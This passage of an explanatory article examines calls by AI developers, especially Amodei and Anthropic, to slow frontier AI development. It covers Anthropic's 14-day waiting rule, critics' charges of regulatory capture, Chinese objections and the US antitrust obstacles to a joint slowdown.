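Anthropic adopted a smaller rule at the same time. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle of AI improving AI from accelerating out of control.

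In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will reach a dangerous level after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then add up to 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each would add up to 12 to 18 months, within the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain. These totals are upper limits, because researchers could go on using the previous model while they waited.

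The delay is also weak evidence about whether a call to slow down can coordinate rivals, since the company that slowed down is the one whose chief executive wrote the essay. Google's conduct is a better test. Hassabis supported the call in September, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google may have tested all four thoroughly, and Amodei never asked companies to stop releasing models. But the coverage of Amodei's second essay includes no announcement by Google of a delay like Anthropic's, and critics used Google's releases to mock the idea that anyone was slowing down.

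### Are the leaders protecting their position?

Critics of the calls often allege *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. After the November essay, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam warned that companies with large legal teams would be able to write the rules aimed at them and shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

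In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a different objection. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was sincere. But he did not want Anthropic to set the pace for everyone, because it was winning that race and preparing to sell shares.

Chinese critics saw the calls as a way to protect the United States. Alberto quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

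The strongest answer to Sacks and Le Pogam is that Amodei has asked for things that a company seeking protection would normally avoid. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he does not want compliance with a safety law to shield developers from lawsuits. A wait that applied only to models advancing the frontier, as Anthropic's does, would also burden the leader more than a start-up still catching up. In July, employees of several competing companies asked for the same kind of restraint.

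This answer works less well against the Chinese charge, because Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he repeated his call to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Someone in Beijing could reasonably doubt a joint slowdown offered by a country that has promised to stay ahead. The two governments did agree in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which requires less trust than a slowdown.

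Karpf's objection also still holds, though Amodei now accepts part of it. In November, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Both want binding rules, and they disagree mainly about how much influence the leading company should have over those rules.

A joint call to slow down also invites suspicion, even if the developers are sincere, because they could profit from it. Developers now replace their models within months and have to pay for the next one before the last has earned much. If they all slowed down, each model would sell for longer and they could spend less on computing power. A slowdown that would ruin a company acting alone might make the whole group more profitable, while customers waited longer for better products. Antitrust law is partly meant to prevent such arrangements between rivals.

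### Why rivals cannot simply agree

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. In the United States, the main obstacle is the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts condemn the agreement without studying its effects in detail. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release no frontier model for six months, a court could treat this as a limit on output. Prosecutors could then bring criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

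Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law for an agreement to slow down. An association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), because the Sherman Act is based on the premise that competition is good for the public, and exceptions are up to Congress. Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument.

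The law allows some kinds of slowdown. The table summarizes the general legal position in the United States, though the details of an agreement could change it.

| Way of slowing down | Antitrust risk | Closest example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company delays its own model | None, if it decides alone | Anthropic's postponed pretraining |
| A company matches a rival's public promise | Low, unless the two have agreed to act together | Altman's promise to admit evaluators |
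| Rivals jointly ask the government for rules | Low, because courts protect joint lobbying | The employees' letter |
| Rivals agree on technical safety standards | Moderate, since courts weigh benefits against harm | Part of Amodei's second step |
| Rivals agree to delay models or limit progress | High without government approval | The rest of his second step |
| Congress makes every developer wait | None, because nobody has to make an agreement | His proposed 60 to 90 days |

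Congress could approve an agreement to slow down by exempting it from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Trump would have to want a slowdown to use the Act this way.

The antitrust obstacle therefore explains why the developers have not signed a pact, and why Amodei, who asked his rivals to slow down in September, asked Congress for a waiting period in November. But any company may wait as long as it likes on its own, so the obstacle doesn't explain why Google kept up its releases or why Anthropic chose to wait 14 days instead of 60.
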